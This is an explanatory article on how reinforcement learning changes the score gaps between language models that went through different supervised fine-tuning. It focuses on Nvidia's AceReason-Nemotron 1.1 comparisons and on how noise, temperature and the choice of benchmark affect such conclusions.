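# Does reinforcement learning bring differently fine-tuned language models to the same performance?

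## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow one another

Developers usually train language models for mathematics and programming in stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably work through a problem and state an answer. Two later stages train it to do so. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One base model can go through many versions of SFT, and the resulting models can score far apart on the same test. When each model then goes through the same RL, these differences nearly vanish in some experiments and persist, grow or reverse in others.

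The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers fine-tuned a base model on thousands of worked examples, then ran RL on questions with checkable answers. They used the improved model to build a larger set of about 800,000 examples for a second round of SFT, and finished with more RL. The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family follow much the same recipe, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples. Researchers call SFT on answers from a stronger model, the teacher, distillation. Other groups have often started their own RL runs from these distilled models.

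RL can work without SFT. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, and its accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Skipping SFT does more harm on other tasks. In *ACLArena* (2026), a study of multi-stage training for AI agents, RL on search tasks without prior SFT lowered the share of validly formatted outputs and caused more outputs to be cut off.

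### What each stage optimises

SFT compares the model's predictions with an example answer, token by token. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss for a question $x$ and an example answer $y$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the training set. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, also called the policy, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability it gives to the next token of the example, given the question and the tokens so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The largest corrections therefore fall where the example departs most from what the model would have written.

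RL can only reinforce answers that the model itself produces during sampling, whereas SFT can pull a model towards answers it would almost never give. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference by rewriting SFT as an unusual form of RL. In this version, only an exact copy of the example is rewarded, and the reward is one divided by the model's probability of producing it, so less likely examples earn larger rewards.

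An automatic check supplies the reward. For mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a box and a program compares it with the known answer. For code, a program runs the solution against test cases. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a typical training step. The model generates 8 or 16 complete answers (rollouts) to each of 128 questions, and is updated once after all the answers have been scored.

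Most of the relevant experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO judges each rollout against the others for the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the rollout gets this same number. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

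In a group of 8 rollouts of which 3 are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. Rarer outcomes get larger advantages, positive or negative. A single correct rollout among 8 would get +2.65, while each of 7 correct ones would get only +0.38.

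If all 8 rollouts are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A model that answers a question correctly half the time will almost always produce a mixed group, with both correct and wrong rollouts. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, only about a third of groups are mixed. Two models with different starting scores can therefore get quite different amounts of training from the same questions.

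*DAPO* (2025) reports that questions for which every sampled answer was correct became more common during training, which left fewer questions in each batch that the model could learn from. Its method discards groups whose answers all received the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In a run described in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), this filter removed 60.7% of the groups.

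### Exploration, temperature and distance from the start

Since RL works on what the model happens to sample, the variety of its samples matters. Policy entropy measures that variety. At each step the model has a probability for every possible next token, and the entropy of that step is

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $a$ runs over the vocabulary. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy as the average of this quantity over the tokens of sampled answers. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. RL tends to push entropy down, because it concentrates probability on answers that have already won. In one run from *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over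 250 steps as it stopped exploring. A starting point that SFT has already made very certain has less room for this.

Developers can set the sampling temperature directly. The model computes a raw score $z_a$ for each token $a$, and sampling at temperature $T$ picks that token with probability proportional to $\exp(z_a/T)$. If one token is nine times as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is about 39 times as likely at $T = 0.6$. Answers become more varied as the temperature rises, and eventually incoherent. The temperature can be set separately for RL and for testing.

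KL divergence measures how far one model's output distribution has moved from another's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between two models is zero when they assign the same probabilities. The original GRPO objective includes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model being trained and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model at the start of RL. A strong penalty would keep two runs near their different starting points, which should work against convergence. In practice the penalty is often weak or absent. *DeepSeekMath* used a multiplier of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty, as did the ByteDance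 team.

### How researchers score the models

The basic score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Because sampling is random, researchers draw $n$ answers per question and report the average, written avg@n. On a 30-question test, Liu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the score fell from 1.8 percentage points with 16 answers per question to 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. More sampling does not make up for the small number of questions, each of which is worth 3.3 points.

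A different score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that became standard. Sample $n \geq k$ answers to a question, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

then average over questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong.

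Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model leads on pass@1 by 53% to 13%, but with 20 attempts per problem the second leads by 84% to 67%, because the first almost never solves the hardest problem. GRPO needs at least one correct rollout to learn from a question, so pass@k is a rough guide to how many questions it can learn from.

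The same few tests recur across the experiments:

- AIME is a qualifying competition for the US mathematics olympiad, with 30 problems a year that each have a single whole-number answer.
- HMMT is a harder, university-organised mathematics tournament, whose February round supplies about 30 final-answer problems.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, most of them easier than AIME.
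- LiveCodeBench tests algorithmic programming on competition problems, grouped by release date so that researchers can choose recent ones.
- OlympiadBench draws on problems from past olympiads.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports strong signs that the 2024 AIME problems had leaked into training data, which makes AIME 2025 the safer comparison. It also records a score of 95% on AIME 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5, so these tests no longer separate the best models. They still separate the small open models that most SFT-and-RL experiments use, though those models' scores are informative mainly relative to one another.

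### How starting points come to differ

Fine-tuned models differ most obviously in how much supervised data they were trained on. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Adding new questions and adding more answers to the same questions both raised scores, and in a regression over the seven models, the number of questions had nearly twice the weight of the number of answers. However, Yu and colleagues review several experiments in which fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability.

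The choice of examples matters too. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that training on the shortest examples raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection. Short answers resemble what the model already writes and are easier to learn.

Developers also decide how many epochs, or passes through the data, to run. In the Nvidia experiments, accuracy climbed until about the fifth epoch and then levelled off. Developers choose a teacher model too, and a stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that teachers that reason directly to a conclusion can be more useful than those whose solutions branch in many directions.

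Finally, many newer methods change the SFT loss itself by multiplying each token's term by a weight. DFT, for example, uses the model's own probability for the token as the weight, so unlikely tokens affect training less than in ordinary SFT. In *PriFT* (2026), the model trained with DFT was stronger before RL than the one trained with ordinary SFT, but it gained less from RL.

### Why developers care

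That last result is a problem for companies that divide the work between teams. According to Kang and colleagues, separate teams often handle SFT and RL, and each optimises its own metrics. The SFT team hands over its best-scoring model, assuming it will also be the best after RL. When the final model disappoints, it is hard to tell whether the RL went wrong or the starting model was poor.

Running RL on every candidate SFT model would show which one gives the best final result, but RL takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek put the training of R1 at 41,000 GPU-hours and that of R1-Zero at 101,000, compared with 5,000 for creating the SFT data. Kang and colleagues warn that short trial runs are not a reliable substitute, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. If RL erased the differences between starting points, developers could use the cheapest adequate SFT model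 without refining it further. If RL preserved the differences, a better SFT model would lead to a better final model. If RL reversed them, improving the SFT model could make the final model worse.

### What "convergence" can mean

"The same performance" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The strongest claim about scores is that the models score equally after RL. Kang and colleagues found something close to this in one model family, Qwen3, where more SFT data substantially raised the score after SFT but left the score after RL about the same. With Mistral models trained by the same procedure, the models with better SFT still scored higher after RL.

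A weaker claim is that the starting-point gap, the score difference between two starting points, shrinks while the order stays the same. In the Nvidia experiment, a gap of 6.6 points on AIME 2024 shrank to 1.6. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) points out that a difference between final models combines where each one started with how much it learned during RL. Suppose two models start at 60% and 50%, and RL adds 12 points to the stronger and 18 to the weaker. They finish at 72% and 68%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 4, and the better SFT model is still the better choice.

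Models with equal scores can still behave differently. Suppose one model always solves the same 15 of 30 problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each of the 30 half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts per problem the first still scores 50% and the second scores over 99%. Real models show milder versions of this. *Don't Mask the Environment* compares two SFT methods at 8 billion parameters and reports that, with few attempts per task, one method trailed by 1.3 points both before and after RL. With the most attempts, the same method trailed by 2.2 points before RL and led by 3.4 points after it. Work that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews also suggests that the training route affects behaviour, since SFT followed by RL tended to concentrate a model's outputs, while RL applied directly could raise pass@1 and pass@k together.

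## The Nvidia experiment in which a 6.6-point gap shrank to 1.6

The drop from 6.6 points to 1.6 comes from one comparison in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, which Nvidia released in June 2025. Liu and colleagues tested whether a better SFT model still gives a better final model after large-scale RL. They concluded that it does, provided the RL works well, but that the gap between models narrows significantly during RL. Both findings hold on AIME 2024. Results on other tests are less consistent, and on two of them a gap between models grew.

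### Three starting points

The team built seven SFT datasets of increasing size, v1 to v7. Up to v4, it added new questions, each with a single answer. From v5, it also collected several answers per question, and v7 has about the same questions as v6 but nearly twice as many answers to each. The smallest dataset has 18,000 mathematics and 18,000 programming examples, and the largest has 1.2 million and 1.0 million. The team trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each dataset until the model's accuracy levelled off.

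Two of the seven resulting models, called SFT-v5 and SFT-v7 here, went on to the RL comparison. (These version numbers are unrelated to those of LiveCodeBench releases.) The third starting point was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the six small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on its 800,000 examples. It has the same base model as the other two and the same teacher, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers in Nvidia's SFT data, according to slides that Liu and colleagues presented in April 2026.

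SFT-v7 began at 62.0% on AIME 2024 and the DeepSeek model at 55.5%. SFT-v5 was 6.6 points behind SFT-v7, so it began at about 55.4%, level with the DeepSeek model. SFT-v5 was better than the DeepSeek model at programming, however. It scored roughly 43% on LiveCodeBench v5, which covers problems from August 2024 to February 2025, while the DeepSeek model scored 37.6% and SFT-v7 scored 48.8%.

### The training schedule

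The RL recipe came from *AceReason-Nemotron*, an Nvidia project in which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had developed it on DeepSeek's distilled models a month before. They took mathematics problems from public collections and kept only those that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly by majority vote over up to eight attempts. This and other filters left about 49,000 problems. They updated the model only once per batch of rollouts, because with two or four updates its entropy collapsed after around 100 steps.

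Training ran in stages that limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000. The 8,000-token stage at first made the models worse. When it began, about 30% of sampled answers ran past the limit. Over the first 600 steps, SFT-v7's average answer shrank from more than 5,000 tokens to around 4,000, and after 1,200 steps its AIME 2025 score had dropped from 48.4% to 44.6%.

The stage still improved later results. A model that had gone through it reached 56.7% on AIME 2025 in the 16,000-token stage, whereas one that had skipped it stalled at 51.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's answers are too long and complex for a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce well, and that the tight limit forces the model to reason more compactly, so that it can make better use of the extra tokens in later stages.

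For the 24,000-token stage, the team also kept only about 2,500 difficult problems, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a question it always answers correctly. Chen and colleagues had tested this choice on the DeepSeek model. It scored 65.9% on AIME 2024 after training on about 2,200 problems that it had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts, compared with 63.3% after training on the full set.

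Nvidia's released models also went through two stages of RL on programming problems before the last mathematics stage. The comparison of the three starting points used RL on mathematics problems only.

### How far the gap closed

On AIME 2024, SFT-v5 started 6.6 points behind SFT-v7, and RL reduced the gap to 1.6 points, 24% of its original size. Liu and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model, which started level with SFT-v5, also finished at a similar level.

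The final scores can be estimated from other experiments in the study, in which SFT-v7 finished the last mathematics stage at 70.2% or 71.4%, depending on how the training treated answers that exceeded the length limit. If the 1.6-point gap refers to the end of that stage, SFT-v5 finished at about 69% or 70%. Chen and colleagues report 69.0% for the DeepSeek model after mathematics-only RL.

The remaining 1.6-point gap is hard to distinguish from zero, given sampling noise of about 0.7 points in each score, but the reduction from 6.6 points is too large for that noise to explain. Sampling more answers cannot show how much the result would change if someone repeated the RL, and the study reports no repeated runs. Even changing how the final stage handled overlong answers moved SFT-v7's score by 1.2 points, equal to three quarters of the remaining gap.

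The gap narrowed partly because SFT-v7, the leading model, began to level off in the 32,000-token stage. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of improving an already strong model. It is unknown whether SFT-v5 would have caught up completely with more training.

The weaker model also narrowed the gap in programming, which is more surprising because these runs contained no programming problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, the gap between the two Nvidia models fell from 5.5 points to 1.6 by the end of the 24,000-token stage. Most of the improvement in programming came during the 16,000-token stage.

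The DeepSeek model started further behind and caught up less. Mathematics-only RL raised its LiveCodeBench v5 score from 37.6% to 44.4%, while SFT-v7 reached between 52.0% and 53.5% after its own mathematics stages. The gap shrank from 11.2 points to between 7.6 and 9.1.

Liu and colleagues also measured pass@k for SFT-v5 and SFT-v7 before and after mathematics-only RL. SFT-v5, the weaker model before RL, again gained more. This is evidence against the idea that RL only made SFT-v5 more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, because greater consistency alone improves pass@k little when the model gets many attempts at each problem.

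The finished AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 model's advantage over SFT-v7 depended on the test. On AIME 2025, it shrank from 8.3 points with 8 attempts to 1.2 with 128. The paper explains that AIME answers are whole numbers of at most three digits, so a model with enough attempts can guess some correctly. Programs are much harder to guess, and on LiveCodeBench v6, which covers February to May 2025, the advantage was still 5 points with 128 attempts. When RL started from the DeepSeek model, Chen and colleagues found an advantage of about 10 points on the same test throughout the range from 1 to 1,024 attempts.

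RL also enabled both models to solve problems they had failed before. On each LiveCodeBench release, the model trained from SFT-v7 with the full recipe solved more than ten problems that SFT-v7 had failed in all 128 attempts. The model trained from the DeepSeek start solved 30 such problems on one release and 23 on the other, but its starting model had only 64 attempts at each problem, which somewhat inflates these counts.

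### The gap that stayed open on AIME 2025

On AIME 2025, which has the same format as AIME 2024, SFT-v5 again narrowed its gap with SFT-v7, but the DeepSeek model did not. Liu and colleagues report that it remained substantially behind SFT-v7, and suggest that RL has limited ability to close a gap when the initial models differ significantly in quality.

That explanation does not fit the starting scores well. The DeepSeek model began at 39.0% on AIME 2025, 9.4 points behind SFT-v7. SFT-v5 presumably started at 41% or below, since scores had climbed with each version and the last enlargement of the dataset, which produced v7, raised the score from 41.3% to 49.3%. Liu and colleagues also describe SFT-v5 as matching the DeepSeek model in mathematics. The two models therefore started about equally far behind SFT-v7 and went through the same recipe, but one closed much more of the gap.

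"Quality" could mean something other than the AIME score. The DeepSeek model was clearly weaker at programming, and it was trained on a different set of questions, while v5 and v7 shared a data pipeline. Either difference might affect how a model responds to RL. But then the explanation needs a measure of quality, other than the starting AIME score, that can be taken before RL begins.

The intermediate scores show roughly when the DeepSeek model fell behind. The table combines Chen and colleagues' results for training that started from the DeepSeek model with those of the best reported run from SFT-v7 at each point. NVIDIA's *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning* lists the same final scores, 69.0% and 53.6%, for a model trained on mathematics through all four lengths.

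| Test and stage | DeepSeek start | SFT-v7 start | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, before RL | 55.5 | 62.0 | 6.5 |
| AIME 2024, after 16,000-token stage | 62.2 | 67.6 | 5.4 |
| AIME 2024, after mathematics-only RL | 69.0 | 71.4 | 2.4 |
| AIME 2025, before RL | 39.0 | 48.4 | 9.4 |
| AIME 2025, after 16,000-token stage | 50.2 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| AIME 2025, after mathematics-only RL | 53.6 | 63.5 | 9.9 |

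Up to the 16,000-token limit, the gap shrank on both tests. After that, the DeepSeek model gained 3.4 points on AIME 2025, while SFT-v7 gained 6.7. On AIME 2024, the DeepSeek model gained more over the same period, 6.8 points compared with 3.8 for SFT-v7. A general limit on what the DeepSeek model could learn from hard problems should have held it back on both tests. Each test has 30 questions, so 10 points equal three questions, and the difference between the tests may reflect a few problems that suited one model and not the other.

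### Before and after the full recipe

The released models, which also went through the programming stages, allow a wider comparison. AceReason-Nemotron 1.0 started from the DeepSeek model and version 1.1 from SFT-v7. Nvidia says it used the same RL recipe for both. The table adds two tests: BRUMO, a university-run mathematics olympiad, and EvalPlus, a set of mostly short programming tasks with extra test cases. Each score cell gives the DeepSeek start first and the SFT-v7 start second.

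| Test | Scores before RL | Gap before | Scores after RL | Gap after | Remaining share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 / 62.0 | 6.5 | 69.0 / 72.6 | 3.6 | 55% |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 / 48.4 | 9.4 | 53.6 / 64.8 | 11.2 | 119% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.3 / 31.1 | 4.8 | 33.9 / 42.9 | 9.0 | 188% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 51.2 / 59.4 | 8.2 | 62.2 / 69.8 | 7.6 | 93% |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 / 94.1 | 1.3 | 94.1 / 95.3 | 1.2 | 92% |
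| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 / 48.8 | 11.2 | 51.8 / 57.2 | 5.4 | 48% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 / 43.8 | 9.7 | 44.1 / 52.1 | 8.0 | 82% |
| EvalPlus | 80.4 / 83.4 | 3.0 | 84.6 / 84.8 | 0.2 | 7% |

The model that started ahead also finished ahead on all eight tests. The gap narrowed on six of them, by about half on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench v5 but by less than a point on MATH-500 and BRUMO. It widened on AIME 2025 and HMMT, and nearly doubled on HMMT because RL added 11.8 points to SFT-v7 and 7.6 to the DeepSeek model. Averaged over the eight tests, the gap fell from 6.8 points to 5.8. Whether RL appears to reduce or enlarge a starting advantage therefore depends on which tests are used.

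The gap tended to close most on the older tests. On AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench v5 and EvalPlus, the average gap halved, from 5.5 points to 2.6, while on the four tests made up of 2025 problems it rose from 8.0 to 9.0. Leaked problems might be part of the reason, since there are signs that AIME 2024 reached training data, and Liu and colleagues regard AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v6 as less exposed. But leakage probably doesn't explain all of the difference. MATH-500 and EvalPlus leave little room for strong models' scores to differ, and Chen and colleagues excluded programming problems released after 1 August 2024 from their RL data, which should protect LiveCodeBench v5 from leakage during RL.

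NVIDIA's model card, *AceReason Nemotron 1.1 7B*, gives as its main result that stronger SFT models still produce better results after RL, but with a narrower gap. For these two models, the evidence that the stronger SFT model stays ahead is much firmer than the evidence that the gap narrows.

### Temperature as a condition on the result

Liu and colleagues claim that a better start leads to a better finish, provided the sampling temperature during RL suits the model. They judge this by "temperature-adjusted entropy", which is the policy's entropy computed after the temperature has flattened or sharpened its probabilities. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing a temperature that keeps this entropy around 0.3.

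To show the effect, they ran the 16,000-token stage at three temperatures and tested every resulting model at temperature 0.6.

| Training temperature | Entropy at the start | Entropy later | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | stayed below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | rose to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
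| 1.0 | 0.4 | fell to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

At a sampling temperature of 0.6, the model kept producing answers it already favoured, so it had little new to learn from. The run at 1.0 also failed. It began with the most varied answers, but more of them were wrong, and early rewards were 3–4% lower than at 0.85. Nvidia's researchers conjecture that the low rewards pushed the model back towards safe choices, which would explain why its entropy fell. At 0.85, exploration earned rewards often enough for entropy to rise.

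The evidence for 0.3 as a target is weaker than the evidence that temperature matters. On AIME 2025, the run at temperature 1.0 did as well as the run at 0.85, even though its entropy fell. The paper mentions multiple trials behind the rule, but these three runs don't show that 0.3 works better than, say, 0.25 or 0.35.

The choice of temperature changed the AIME 2024 score by 3.0 points within a single stage, almost twice the 1.6-point gap that remained between SFT-v5 and SFT-v7. A developer who trained SFT-v7 at a temperature of 0.6 and SFT-v5 at a well-chosen one could easily see the weaker starting model finish with the higher score, and might wrongly blame the SFT data.

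It also makes "the same RL" ambiguous. SFT models differ in output entropy, so one fixed temperature gives them different amounts of exploration. Following the entropy rule evens out exploration but may require a different temperature for each model. The two procedures may leave different gaps between the models, so researchers should report which one they used.

### What the three starting points share

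A comparison of three models from one base is weak evidence about other bases. Kang and colleagues, for instance, got different results with Qwen3 and Mistral models. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already learned most of the needed mathematics in pretraining, RL could bring it out from either SFT-v5 or SFT-v7, so the two would end up close together. A base model that had learned less mathematics might depend more on what SFT had taught it.

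The shared teacher may also have helped narrow the gap. All three models had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so they probably entered RL with similar habits of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also screened the mathematics problems for RL, so the training rewarded success on questions the teacher could already answer. Models that had learned from different teachers, or from human solutions, could respond to RL less similarly.

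The range of starting scores is narrow too. Liu and colleagues had seven SFT models, but the four trained on the smallest datasets, v1 to v4, do not appear in the RL comparison. Those would have been a harder test, because SFT-v5 had already learned to write long solutions and could solve more than half of AIME 2024, which gave it plenty of correct rollouts to learn from. A model fine-tuned on 36,000 examples would have had fewer, and these runs do not show whether RL would have brought it within 1.6 points as well.

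## Measuring whether two starting points converge

The gap between SFT-v5 and SFT-v7 fell from 6.6 points to 1.6, but the meaning of that drop depends on the noise in the scores, how close the models were to the maximum score, and when training stopped. With more than two starting points, the models' ranking also matters.

### Remaining share, slope and rank

Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be the scores of the stronger and weaker starting points before RL, and $a_1$ and $b_1$ the scores of the same two models afterwards. The remaining share is

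$$s = \frac{a_1 - b_1}{a_0 - b_0}.$$

For the two Nvidia models, the share of the starting gap that remains after RL is 1.6/6.6, or 24%. A share of 100% means that RL added the same number of points to both models, and zero means that they finished level. A share above 100% means that the gap grew, and a negative share means that the model that started weaker finished ahead. The measure is unstable when the starting gap is small. One extra point in the final gap raises the share by 15 percentage points if the models started 6.6 points apart, and by 50 if they started 2 points apart.

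With many starting points, researchers can plot each model's final score against its initial score and fit a straight line. For two models, the slope of that line is the share of their initial gap that remains after training. For more than two, the slope is the average of this share across all pairs, weighted by the square of each pair's initial gap. A slope of 1 means initial advantages carry over in full.

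A slope near zero does not guarantee that the models have converged, as an invented example with four models shows.

| | Before RL | After RL, case 1 | After RL, case 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 74 | 90 |
| Model D | 70 | 76 | 70 |
| Average gap between pairs | 16.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| Slope | | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0 |

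In case 1, the average gap shrinks by 80% and the models stay in the same order. Model D is still the best choice, but a developer loses little by picking another. In case 2, the final scores are as far apart as the initial ones, so the choice of starting point matters as much as before, but a developer can no longer use the initial scores to make that choice.

The rank correlation in the table is Spearman's, which compares the two orderings and runs from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). R², the fraction of the variation in final scores that the fitted line accounts for, is 1 in case 1 and 0 in case 2. Neither measure shows how large the final gaps are.

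Kang and colleagues report an R² of 0.43 for the line fitted to one set of Llama 3 models with different SFT. When they varied the number of examples and epochs, the rank correlation was 0.75 for Llama 3 and 0.78 for Mistral. When they varied which examples the models saw, it was about 0.7 for both. Models that performed better after SFT therefore tended to perform better after RL, with many exceptions. They also fitted the line to a random half of the models and used it to predict the results of the other half. Over 100 repetitions with Llama 3, the average R² was 0.57 with a reported error of 0.29, so the apparent strength of the relationship depended heavily on how the models were split.

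### Noise from sampled answers

If each AIME 2024 score has the standard deviation of 0.7 points that Liu and colleagues give, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.7^2}$, or about 1.0, because the two errors are independent. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 1.6 points about one time in ten, but almost never by as much as 6.6.

The gap narrowed by an estimated 5.0 points. This estimate combines four noisy scores and has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An estimated 24% of the original gap remained, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the data are compatible with the gap closing completely or only halving.

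An independent evaluation supports the figure of 0.7. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 ten times, with one answer per question each time. The scores averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. Averaging over 64 answers per question would divide that standard deviation by eight, to about 0.8.

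The same study found that this model's score varied by up to 6 points between computing clusters, even with the same settings. Comparing scores from different laboratories can therefore create a false gap or hide a real one. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek's own figure of 55.5% for the DeepSeek model, while Nvidia measured the 62.0% for SFT-v7. Nvidia followed DeepSeek's evaluation settings, but the starting gap between those two models is still less certain than the one between SFT-v5 and SFT-v7.

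### Noise from the choice of questions

The small number of AIME questions adds noise of its own. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's result $A$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

Here $x$ is a question and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the model's answer. The last term comes from that randomness, and averaging over several answers to each question reduces it. The term before it comes from differences in difficulty between questions, so sampling more answers per question doesn't change it.

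Part of this noise cancels when researchers compare both models question by question on the same test, because a hard question lowers both scores. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If researchers compare only the overall scores and sample one answer per problem, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they compare the models problem by problem and sample many answers for each, 2 to 4 points are enough.

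There are no paired results for the Nvidia models, but Wang's measurements on other tests allow a rough estimate of the question noise. On MATH-500, the question noise in a paired comparison was typically less than half the noise from single sampled answers. It was about a sixth for two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on repairing real software. On AIME 2024, the noise from single answers is about 8 points for a gap between two models. If the ratios there are similar, the question noise would be between 1.3 and 4 points, more than the remaining sampling noise of 1.0. The final gap would then be indistinguishable from zero, and at the upper end even the starting gap would be an uncertain measure of the difference in ability on competition problems in general.

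Question noise is easy to overlook because it does not appear in a plot of scores during training. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so two curves can look smooth and well separated even if the difference comes from only a few of them.

### Noise from training runs

RL also involves chance, in the order of the questions and in the answers that the model samples. *The Illusion of Diversity* repeated GRPO training three times at each of two model sizes, and the final scores, averaged over six mathematics tests, had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.44 points. Scores on single tests vary more. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of the same recipe finished at 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME 2024, while their averages over six tests all fell between 49.5% and 50.2%. Each AIME score was based on only 16 answers per question, though, so chance in sampling those answers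 could account for most of that spread. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points between runs with 7 billion parameters, and less than 0.5 points between runs with 32 billion.

Variation between random seeds can change which method wins a close comparison. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two RL methods and three random seeds. On AIME, one method scored 0.1 points lower than the other with the first seed, 1.0 higher with the second and 0.5 lower with the third. Larger differences between starting points can remain after RL. *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, ran RL three times from the same early SFT checkpoint, and the scores varied by at most 0.9 points on any test. On every test, RL from this checkpoint beat RL from later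 ones by more than the variation between runs.

If Nvidia's AIME 2024 scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 points for the final gap of 1.6 and about 2.0 points for the narrowing of 5.0. The narrowing would therefore probably still be real.

SFT runs can differ by much more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. Two copies scored about 76% and the other 68.7%. Every effect of data or recipe that they had been trying to interpret was smaller than that difference. To decide how many runs a comparison needs, they use the standard formula

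$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

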